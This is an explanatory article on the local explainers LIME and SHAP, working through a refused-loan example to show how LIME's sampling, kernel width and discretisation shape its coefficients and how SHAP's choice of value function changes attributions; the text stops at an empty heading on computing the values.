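# Local post-hoc explainers such as LIME and SHAP, and whether an explainer may use the instance it explains

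## What a local post-hoc explanation is

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two of the best-known tools in explainable artificial intelligence, the part of machine learning research that tries to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. Each takes a trained model and a single input, and returns one number for every feature of that input. The number is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the model's prediction.

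### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes four facts about an applicant and returns the probability that they will default. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.40. One applicant earns 32,000 a year, owes 14,000, has held her job for two years and has missed three payments on earlier debts. The model returns 0.62, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

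The model is a function, f, that turns a list of values into an output. Its developers fitted it to the records of past loans. Its features are income, debt, years in the job and missed payments. This applicant's four values together form the instance, x, and the score of 0.62 is the prediction, f(x). The true label, y, is whether she would have defaulted, which nobody ever finds out for a refused applicant.

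"Your score was above 0.40" is a true answer to her question, but it only repeats the decision. The bank could instead tell her what would have changed the outcome, such as one fewer missed payment. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Or it could give her a feature attribution, which assigns a number to each feature. With invented figures, hers might be: missed payments +0.25, debt +0.14, income +0.06, years in the job −0.03. If the model's average prediction over past applicants is 0.20, these numbers sum to the difference between that average and her score of 0.62. This property, that attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, is called local accuracy. The textbook chapter *Local Model-Agnostic Methods* classifies LIME and Shapley values (the rule for dividing a total on which SHAP is based) as attribution methods, and puts counterfactuals in a separate,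 example-based family.

The two kinds of answer serve different purposes. The +0.25 does not mean that clearing her missed payments would get the applicant the loan. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties researchers demand of explanations, uses a loan applicant to make this point. Someone who will act on a list of features needs it to be free of false positives, because she expects the output to change when she changes those features. A scientist looking for hypotheses in a model of protein interactions can weed out false positives and is more concerned about omissions.

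LIME and SHAP have been applied to lending. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a credit model that uses SHAP to rank the features overall and attaches a LIME chart to each applicant's decision.

### Post-hoc, local, faithful

The bank could have avoided the problem by using a scorecard that anyone can read directly, with a set number of points for each missed payment and a fixed limit. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "interpretable models" for models like this, whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. The alternative is a post-hoc explainer, a procedure applied to a finished model to explain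 its outputs without changing the model. The explanation it produces is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model over all inputs. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, income might dominate the bank's decisions across all its customers but hardly matter for an applicant whose missed payments alone put her over the limit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, notes this difference and focuses on local explanations because a global explanation that is both accurate and readable is hard to get for a complex model. For a wider view, it proposes showing the user several explained predictions, chosen to cover different features.

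Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model actually does, whether or not the model is any good. If the bank's model penalised people for typing their names in capitals, a faithful explanation would have to include the capitals. Definitions differ on what "does" covers. Ribeiro and his co-authors ask that an explanation match how the model behaves near the instance, while Subhash and colleagues ask that it capture the model's underlying decision-making process. Two models could return identical scores for every application resembling this one but compute them in quite different ways. The first definition would allow them the same explanation, but the second might not. An explainer that only sends inputs and reads outputs cannot tell such models apart.

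Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. They point out that existing tests of faithfulness measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others.

### What an explainer can be given

Explainers differ in what they require. The table sets out the possible ingredients for the refused loan.

| Ingredient | In the loan case | Use in LIME and SHAP |
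|---|---|---|
| The model as a function to query | The explainer submits altered applications and reads off the scores | LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP depend on it |
| The model's internals | The weights of a neural network, for instance | LIME does without them; faster versions of SHAP for particular types of model exploit them |
| The instance's feature values, x | 32,000; 14,000; 2; 3 | Both need them |
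| The prediction, f(x) | 0.62 | One query supplies it; SHAP's numbers must account for it exactly |
| The true label, y | Whether she would have defaulted | Neither uses it |
| Reference data | Applications from past customers | SHAP takes replacement values from them for features it treats as absent; LIME, on text and images, deletes words or greys out patches |

Which explainers can be used depends on access to the model. A company that sells predictions over the internet usually keeps the weights private, which rules out methods that need the model's internals. Methods that only query the model still work, but they can need many queries. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining one prediction takes 500 queries with SHAP and 5,000 with LIME by default. The paper promotes a rival method that needs no extra queries, but the expense is a real obstacle when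 every query goes to a paid language model.

Subhash and her co-authors write an explanation as E(f) if it depends on the model alone and as E(f, x) if it depends on the input too. For an interpretable model, E(f) is simply f. LIME and SHAP are of the form E(f, x), and their inventors say so openly. The published LIME algorithm lists the instance x among its required inputs, alongside the classifier f. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, write the attribution of feature i as φᵢ(f, x). (A full notation would have a place for the reference data as well.)

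A local explainer therefore takes the instance x as an argument, along with the model f. An explanation of why the bank refused this applicant must depend on her application, or it would be identical for every customer. Taken literally, the demand that an explanation not be derived from the instance it explains is a demand for E(f), which depends only on the model, and it rules out local explanation. The demand also has narrower readings that still allow local explanation.

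The notation does not specify how much the explainer's output varies with x. When Rawal and her colleagues changed a defendant's age and length of stay in a check on a classifier for criminal-justice records, SHAP's numbers changed but LIME's did not. The models in the benchmark they used, OpenXAI, include logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. For that model, LIME can recover the same fixed weights at every instance. Rawal and her colleagues count this against LIME because it gives every person the same explanation, whereas OpenXAI scores explainers higher the better they recover the weights. Both positions are defensible, because the weights describe the model correctly but don't show how this defendant differs from any other.

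### The promises of 2016 and 2017

LIME and SHAP both came out of the University of Washington. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME as an algorithm that can faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs near a single instance. They argued that explanations would help people decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it, which of two models to deploy, and how to repair a bad model.

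They supported this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers without machine learning expertise compared explanations of the two classifiers and mostly picked the one that generalised better. LIME helped them more than a simpler baseline that removes features one after another, though the baseline also worked.

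In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students judged the same images both times, so a second look may account for some of the change. People also recognise this flaw as soon as it is pointed out, so we learn less from the experiment about cases where the model's real reasons seem reasonable.

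By 2017 there were many ways of attributing a prediction to features and little guidance on choosing between them. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. They then proved that only one set of numbers of that form satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, the first of which is local accuracy. Those numbers are Shapley values, which game theorists had devised for dividing a joint payoff among players. As Lundberg and Lee state, the values are unique only once one has fixed what it means for a feature to be absent. The theorem leaves that choice open, and different choices can give different numbers for the same prediction.

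### Current use

Rawal and colleagues report that the LIME and SHAP papers together have more than 100,000 citations, and call the two methods the most common in practice. Citations measure researchers' attention more than use, but reviews that count the methods used in studies also find them common, especially SHAP. Of 36 medical studies in the systematic review *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 used SHAP and about 11 used LIME. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* found that SHAP was used for 27 of the 47 black-box models whose developers reported an explanation method. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 22 studies applied an explanation method, 21 of them SHAP and one LIME, with a marked rise in 2025.

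SHAP and LIME are closer in popularity outside medicine. Of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight said they had used SHAP-based methods in language projects and seven said they had used LIME.

This dominance is not universal. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* counted SHAP in only two of 32 studies, against 21 for Grad-CAM and its variants, which use the internals of an image network to highlight regions. Research interest has also partly shifted away from feature attribution. Moshkovitz and her co-authors had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and only 18% were mainly about feature attribution. Yet 70.6% of respondents had used it in their survey of 34 people, mostly academics, who had applied post-hoc methods in a project. As reasons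 for their choice, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research behind the method.

The same survey asked how these users had checked that their explanations were correct. Most commonly, they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge (44.1%). Another 14.7% had made no check and assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said that one was not knowing how to check quality.

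A procedure could produce an explanation for the refused applicant without ever querying the bank's model. It would take her application, the score of 0.62 and the average of 0.20, divide the difference equally, and report +0.105 for each of the four features. These numbers would satisfy local accuracy. Another version could give more to missed payments and debt, since everyone expects those to matter, and a loan officer comparing the list with his own experience would probably approve it. LIME and SHAP are better than this because they query the model on altered applications, so their results contain information about f. But all of these procedures produce the same kind of list, a few signed numbers next to a prediction that the reader already knows.

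A prediction can also have more than one credible list of feature contributions. Rawal and her colleagues used SHAP and their own method to explain a model's prediction that a patient had a 0.235 probability of diabetes. In both explanations, glucose was the most important feature and lowered the probability. The patient's age, 30, raised the probability according to SHAP but lowered it according to the other method. The methods define a contribution differently, so neither is necessarily wrong, but the patient could not tell from the prediction which list to believe or how either relates to the workings of the model. If an explainer sees the instance and its prediction, how do we know that its output describes the model and doesn't just restate the prediction?

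## How LIME fits a simple model near one prediction

To explain one row of a table, LIME's standard software package queries the model 5,000 times, using the instance and altered copies of it. It then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation. The prediction the reader already knows is only one of those outputs, so the coefficients depend on which copies LIME makes and how much weight it gives each one.

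### The objective and the steps

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance x as

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is a family of models simple enough to read, and "argmin" selects the surrogate model g, the member of G that makes the sum on the right smallest. The definition allows decision trees and rule lists, but Ribeiro and his co-authors work with linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

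L measures how badly g imitates the model f near x. It is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy is written in two forms, z for the model and a simplified z′ for the surrogate. The weight πₓ(z) is 1 for a copy identical to x and shrinks towards 0 with distance, so errors on distant copies matter less. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Without it, the best surrogate for a long document might have hundreds of coefficients. For text and images, the penalty is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, which limits g to K features.

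To explain one prediction by the newsgroup classifier that sorted posts into Christianity and atheism, LIME first represents the post as a list that a person can understand, with one entry per word. An entry is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original post is all ones. This list is called the interpretable representation, and it takes this form whatever numbers the classifier computes internally. LIME then makes an altered copy of the post by picking at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It turns the resulting list back into text, runs the classifier on it and records the probability of atheism.

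After many such queries, LIME gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original post and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls. It then selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and fits the final coefficients for those words by least squares. This selection is approximate because finding the best K words exactly would take too long.

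A coefficient of +0.2 for "Posting" would mean that, among copies close to the original, the predicted probability of atheism is about 0.2 higher when that word is present and the other selected words are the same. The classifier had picked up a real regularity in the training data, where 22% of the posts contained "Posting" and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Some reasons cannot appear in such a list. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint covers the whole picture, so hiding patches of it does not reveal that the model relies on the tint. They also concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if a model is strongly curved even close to x. They suggest showing the user how well the surrogate fits, which the package returns as an R² value.

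### Text, images and tables

The kind of data determines what the ones and zeros stand for.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry stands for | A word | A superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) | A range of values in one column |
| 1 means | The word is present | The patch is visible | The copy's value lies in the same range as the instance's |
| 0 means | The word is absent | The patch is grey | The copy's value lies in another range |
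| What replaces the original | Nothing | A plain colour | A value based on the training data |

LIME handles tables differently because it cannot leave a value, such as a debt of 14,000, blank. By default, the package divides each numerical column of the training data into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the rows. To make an altered loan application, it picks a range for each column at random and draws a value inside that range. It treats the columns independently, so it can combine values that never occur together in real applications.

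According to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, the option "sample_around_instance" is off by default, and the package then centres these copies on the mean of the training data rather than on the applicant. Turning the option on may have no effect, because in *lime tabular*, an unofficial copy of the package's source code, the program checks it only if the user has also switched off the division into ranges. *Green LIME* (2025), by contrast, illustrates the method with a cloud of points centred on the instance.

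By default, tabular LIME draws its samples from the whole spread of the training data. With four columns, a sample has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the applicant's range in every column, which gives about 20 matches in 5,000 samples. With ten columns, the chance is about one in a million.

Only the weights are left to make the explanation local, and by default they favor nearby copies only mildly. The package bases distance on the number of columns in which a copy falls outside the instance's range, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the total number of columns. With these settings, a made-up applicant who differs from the real one in every column gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a complete match, regardless of how many columns there are.

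Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the instance enters the calculation only through the ranges it falls into. Two applicants who share all four ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the bank's model scores one at 0.38 and the other at 0.62. This also means tabular LIME cannot satisfy local accuracy, because one set of numbers cannot add up to both scores. An applicant whose income crosses the edge of a range by a single pound may get a quite different explanation.

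Garreau and von Luxburg also show that when the kernel is wide enough to give every copy nearly full weight, a coefficient is the average output for copies inside the instance's range minus the average output for copies outside it. If tabular LIME gave missed payments a coefficient of +0.25, invented applicants in her range for missed payments would score roughly 0.25 higher on average than those in other ranges. The coefficient does describe the model, but over a neighbourhood that includes most of the bank's customers.

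### What the kernel width does

A model with one feature, f(z) = |z|, shows the effect of the width. Its slope at x = 1 is 1. We fit a straight line to samples at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, leaving out the ranges and the complexity penalty. Each sample has the weight exp(−d²/s²), where d is its distance from 1 and s is the width.

| Sample z | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
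| Weight, s = 1 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Weight, s = 3 | 0.641 | 0.895 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.641 |

Because the samples and weights are symmetric about 1, the fitted slope is Σ w(z − 1)f(z) divided by Σ w(z − 1)². For s = 1 the slope is 0.809 / 0.882, or about 0.92. For s = 3 it is 4.354 / 6.919, or about 0.63.

Four of the five points lie on a line of slope 1. All of the error comes from the sample at −1, on the far side of the bend. That sample has almost no weight at the small width but considerable weight at the larger one. The line fitted with the larger width also misses the prediction being explained, giving 1.31 at x = 1 where the model returns 1.

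The same width can give different weights, because the package takes the square root of the formula in the original paper. This example uses the paper's formula. With the package's version, s = 1 gives a slope of 0.76.

In the package, however, a very small width can make every coefficient zero. Gaudel et al. (2022) found this in *s-LIME* at a width of 0.1, when they used tabular LIME to explain a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on wine data. At that width, almost all the copies that still count match the instance in every range. Their simplified forms are identical, so they give the regression no variation to work with. The package also uses ridge regression by default, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the data provide little evidence.

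*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width between these extremes on real problems, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, and advises caution with the defaults. *OptiLIME* (2020) automates the choice of width by trading the surrogate's fit against its stability, though someone still has to decide the balance between them.

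### LIME on linear functions

A linear model has known coefficients, so LIME's coefficients can be checked against them. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) did this first for a simplified tabular LIME, with normally distributed training data and weights based on the actual distance between points. They proved that, with enough samples, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true one, and that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

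But the constant of proportionality varies from feature to feature. In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the data had eight other features that the model did not use. At width 1 and with 10,000 samples, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, about −4.1 for x₂, and about zero for the other eight. LIME found the right features and signs, but a reader would wrongly conclude that x₁ mattered nearly three times as much as x₂.

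At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared while the first remained. Along each feature, the centre of the weighted samples is close to x when the width is small and close to the training average when it is large. At some intermediate width, the centre can fall exactly in the middle of x's range. Samples inside the range then have the same average value as the samples overall, so being in the range appears to make no difference. Someone could deliberately choose such a width to hide a feature.

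Their second paper covers the package's actual defaults, with better news about the width. For a linear model with true coefficient λⱼ on feature j, LIME's coefficient approaches

βⱼ = λⱼ · (average of feature j in the instance's range − mean of its averages in the other ranges)

When the model is linear, the width can no longer cancel a coefficient, because it does not appear in the formula, but the number of ranges still can. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the instance lies just above zero. With four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance falls in the third range, and the bracket equals 2.5 + 0.83, or about 3.3. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance falls in the middle range, and the bracket equals zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison on a ten-feature linear model, and changing from four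 ranges to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

The formula also shows that a tabular LIME coefficient is not a slope. The coefficient for debt has opposite signs for an applicant with low debt and one with high debt, even though each extra pound of debt changes the linear model's output by the same amount for both.

The width also matters for nonlinear models. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width on a smooth, curved model of the wine data, the sign of one coefficient changed. A user would have read the same feature as evidence for the prediction at one width and against it at another. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory because it is well outside the range where coefficients vanish or change sign. Large widths make the explanations more stable but much less local.

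The theory for other kinds of data is less complete but mostly reassuring. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the model is smooth, each patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) similarly reports that a version of LIME without ranges agrees on average with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. So when the model is smooth and there are many samples, LIME measures something close to the model's average sensitivity around x.

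### Different answers from repeated runs

These formulas describe what happens as the number of samples grows, but each real run uses a different, limited random draw. In the |z| example with s = 3, a run that missed the sample at −1 would give a slope of exactly 1 instead of 0.63. Ribeiro and his co-authors expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later warned that LIME explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

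How much LIME's explanations vary between runs depends on the data. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the patches fixed and changing only the random samples. It compared the rankings of the ten most heavily weighted patches using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. LIME averaged 0.889. That is good agreement, but the test covers only the strongest patches, where noise probably affects the ranking least.

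*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) examined LIME on records of business processes, where each input is a sequence of events. LIME tended to become less stable from run to run as the sequences got longer. The correlation between stability and average length was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted decision trees. LIME's repeatability therefore depends on the model being explained as well as on LIME's own settings.

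A user can measure how much LIME's explanations vary by running it several times on the same instance. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that its own stability score for LIME barely depends on the number of runs, although five runs gave somewhat misleading results on one dataset. The extra runs are worth doing before acting on a list that the next run might reorder. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses repeated runs to judge whether a change in how the features are encoded has altered the explanation, treating the variation between random seeds as a noise floor. Its design includes 5,400 LIME explanations of a random forest trained on US census records.

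Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but doesn't remove any error, because the user sees the same random draw each time. It also doesn't help when two nearly identical applicants fall on opposite sides of a range boundary, because their explanations would differ even with unlimited samples.

### The repairs and what they cost

A larger sample reduces random noise. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's coefficients become stable if the sample is large enough, but the size that guarantees this grows exponentially with the number of features and as the width shrinks. At a width of 0.25, the package's default for images, one factor in the bound is e⁶⁴, more than 10²⁷. The proof shows only that a sample this large is enough, and the image results above suggest that a far smaller one often is too. Still, each extra sample requires another query. *Green LIME* replaces the random draw with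 points chosen using the statistical theory of experimental design. It also describes a method that keeps enlarging the sample until the explanation stops changing, so hard cases use more queries than easy ones.

Other methods do without artificial samples. DLIME groups the training data into clusters, finds the instance's nearest neighbours and fits the linear model to real rows, so it returns the same answer every time. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, object that DLIME's user must choose the number of clusters, the number of neighbours and the length of the explanation, and add that researchers have applied it only to classification. MAPLE uses a random forest to weight the training examples. Its surrogate takes the original feature values instead of ones and zeros, so a user can enter new values and see what it predicts, but someone has to train the forest first. SLISE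 looks for the sparse linear model that passes through the instance and fits the most data points within an error the user chooses. Some of those points may be far from the instance.

BELLA sorts the data by distance from the instance and fits a linear model to larger and larger neighbourhoods. It keeps the neighbourhood with the best guaranteed fit, using a measure that also rewards size. In one example, the model predicted 551, BELLA's formula gave 557, and the same formula applied to 476 other instances. Radulovic and colleagues report that BELLA beat LIME, SHAP and MAPLE on nearly all their criteria across a dozen datasets, though they chose these criteria for their own method. BELLA handles only numerical predictions on tabular data. It also never queries the model on new inputs, so it has little information where the data are sparse.

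Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) address a different fault in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. They point out that it makes little sense to advise one loan applicant to increase their salary and a very similar applicant to decrease theirs. Their method, LINEX, creates several neighbourhoods around the instance, in the simplest version by resampling a single set of random copies. It fits a linear model for each neighbourhood, with a cap on the size of every coefficient, and the explanation is the sum of these models. LINEX adjusts the models in turn until none can improve its fit. If two neighbourhoods give a feature opposite signs, its coefficients in the two models end up at opposite caps and cancel. If the signs match, the explanation uses the smaller estimate.

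Dhurandhar and colleagues report that LINEX is much more stable than LIME and imitates the model about equally well. However, LINEX is more cautious about which features it includes. For f(z) = |z| near zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, it will tend to drop z, even though the output depends on nothing else. This may be right for someone seeking advice, since no single direction of change is safe to recommend, but an auditor who wants to know what the model uses would miss the feature.

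*BayLIME* (2020) makes the coefficients more stable by combining the samples with prior beliefs about them, so the result depends partly on assumptions that did not come from the model. Changing the surrogate or the copies can make explanations less stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a trainable decision tree that can follow curves and interactions, and tests it on eight tabular datasets. It finds that linear surrogates give very stable but oversimplified explanations, while more flexible ones can fit the model better but also vary more between runs. *Inpainting Insights* reports a similar trade-off for images. Its variant of LIME fills hidden patches with realistic content instead of grey. Its agreement between runs was 0.852, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.723 for an older variant that also paints in the missing patches.

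## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

LIME's user has to choose the kernel width and the number of ranges, and either choice can change the explanation. SHAP takes its weights from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The rule follows from a few fairness conditions, so nobody has to tune it. But whoever applies it to a model still has to make one major choice, which is how to define the model's output when some features are unknown.

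### Shapley's rule

Suppose Ann can earn 60 on her own, Ben can earn 20, and the two together can earn 100. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, he adds 40. If Ben starts and Ann joins him, she adds 80. Shapley's rule gives each person the average of what they add in the two orders, so Ann gets (60 + 80)/2 = 70 and Ben gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game.

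For n players, let v(S) be what a group S can earn without the others, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty group. Player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what player i adds to the group S. The fraction is the proportion of all n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Four conditions lead to this formula:

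- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the group plays two games, each player's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics combines efficiency and the dummy condition into one axiom, and notes that only the Shapley formula satisfies all the axioms.

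### From players to features

In SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. For the refused loan applicant, v is the average prediction of 0.20 when no features are known, and her score of 0.62 when all four are. SHAP divides the difference, 0.42, among the features. Her four features could become known in 24 different orders. If missed payments come first, their contribution is the change in the model's output between knowing nothing about her and knowing that she missed three. If they come last, it is the change they make once her income, debt and years in the job are known. Her attribution for missed payments is the average of their contributions over all 24 orders.

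Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from conditions on explanations of the form g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros like LIME's. Besides local accuracy, they require missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the bank revises its model so that missed payments add at least as much to the score as before, whatever else is known about the applicant, the attribution for missed payments must not fall.

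Only Shapley values satisfy all three properties, so LIME's hand-picked weights must violate local accuracy or consistency for some models. This gives SHAP an advantage, because a method that violates consistency can lower a feature's attribution when the model changes to depend more on that feature.

The theorem assumes, though, that a sum with one term per feature is a suitable explanation. If debt only matters for people with low incomes, the sum has no term for the combination of debt and income, so SHAP splits its effect between the two features. Consistency compares one feature across two models, not two features in the same model, so it does not guarantee that the applicant would lower her score most by changing the feature with the largest SHAP value.

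### What it means for a feature to be absent

The bank's model cannot score an application with a blank in the income field. SHAP therefore needs a value function, a rule that assigns an output when only some features are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the assumptions behind attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and say that the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

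The interventional value function draws the absent features independently of the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ], with the absent features X_S̄ drawn from the reference data whatever x_S is

If only the applicant's income of 32,000 is known, SHAP fills in the debt, job and payment history of randomly chosen past customers, whatever those customers earned. The observational value function, which many papers call conditional, draws the absent features conditionally on the known ones:

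v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here SHAP fills in the other three values from customers who also earned 32,000. The two versions always give the same result when the features are independent, but real features rarely are.

A model with two features shows the difference. Let f = x₁, so the model does not use x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree 90% of the time. The average prediction is 0.5, and the prediction for the instance x = (1, 1) is 1.

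| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When SHAP draws x₁ independently, learning that x₂ = 1 changes nothing. When it draws x₁ conditionally, learning that x₂ = 1 makes x₁ = 1 much more likely. Averaging over the two orders gives

Interventional: φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and φ₂ = ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

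Observational: φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3 and φ₂ = ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the average. Each pair also satisfies all of Shapley's axioms for its own v. The observational pair meets even the dummy condition, because x₂ is not a dummy under the observational value function. When the coins differ, as in x = (1, 0), the observational values are 0.7 and −0.2, so x₂ gets a negative value although the model never uses it.

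Sarpong and Commey list a third common choice, which replaces every absent feature with its value in one fixed reference input. With (0, 0) as the reference, the instance (1, 1) gets attributions of 1 and 0. With (1, 1) as the reference, both attributions are zero because the instance and the reference are identical.

### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two main versions, observational and interventional, a catch-22. The observational version can credit features that the model ignores, and it requires knowing how the features depend on one another. The interventional version requires querying the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

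Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied within months in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that each version is right for a different question. The interventional version is true to the model because it always gives zero credit to a feature the model does not use. The observational version is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

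Chen and colleagues illustrated this with survey and health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP assigned BMI zero credit, while observational SHAP assigned it some because BMI correlates with the features in the model, and the other features' shares shrank. They see a use for observational SHAP in auditing, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after the developers have removed it. They add that an auditor could also find these correlates with a plain correlation analysis.

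Their lending experiment used a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from the site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its features) fell much further with the interventional ranking. For a linear model, the interventional attribution of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the feature's average, which is also how much the output drops when the feature moves to its average. The experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because the interventional ranking was bound to produce the larger drop. A refused applicant does need that ranking, though. If the bank's model ignored her postcode, an explanation that attributed her refusal to it could persuade her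 to move house without improving her chances.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would rather see the whole group than only the gene the Lasso happened to keep.

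The same experiment weakens the case for the observational version. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes during training, interventional SHAP did about as well as the observational version had. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants to learn about the data may do better by training a suitable model than by changing the explainer.

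Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is the better aim for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model. The two-coin example supports this conclusion. If the coins always agreed, observational SHAP would give 0.25 to each feature for both f = x₁ and f = x₂, so a reader could not tell from the numbers which coin the model uses. Interventional SHAP does distinguish the two models, but only because it queries them on inputs where the coins disagree, which by assumption never happens. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version.

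### Computing the values

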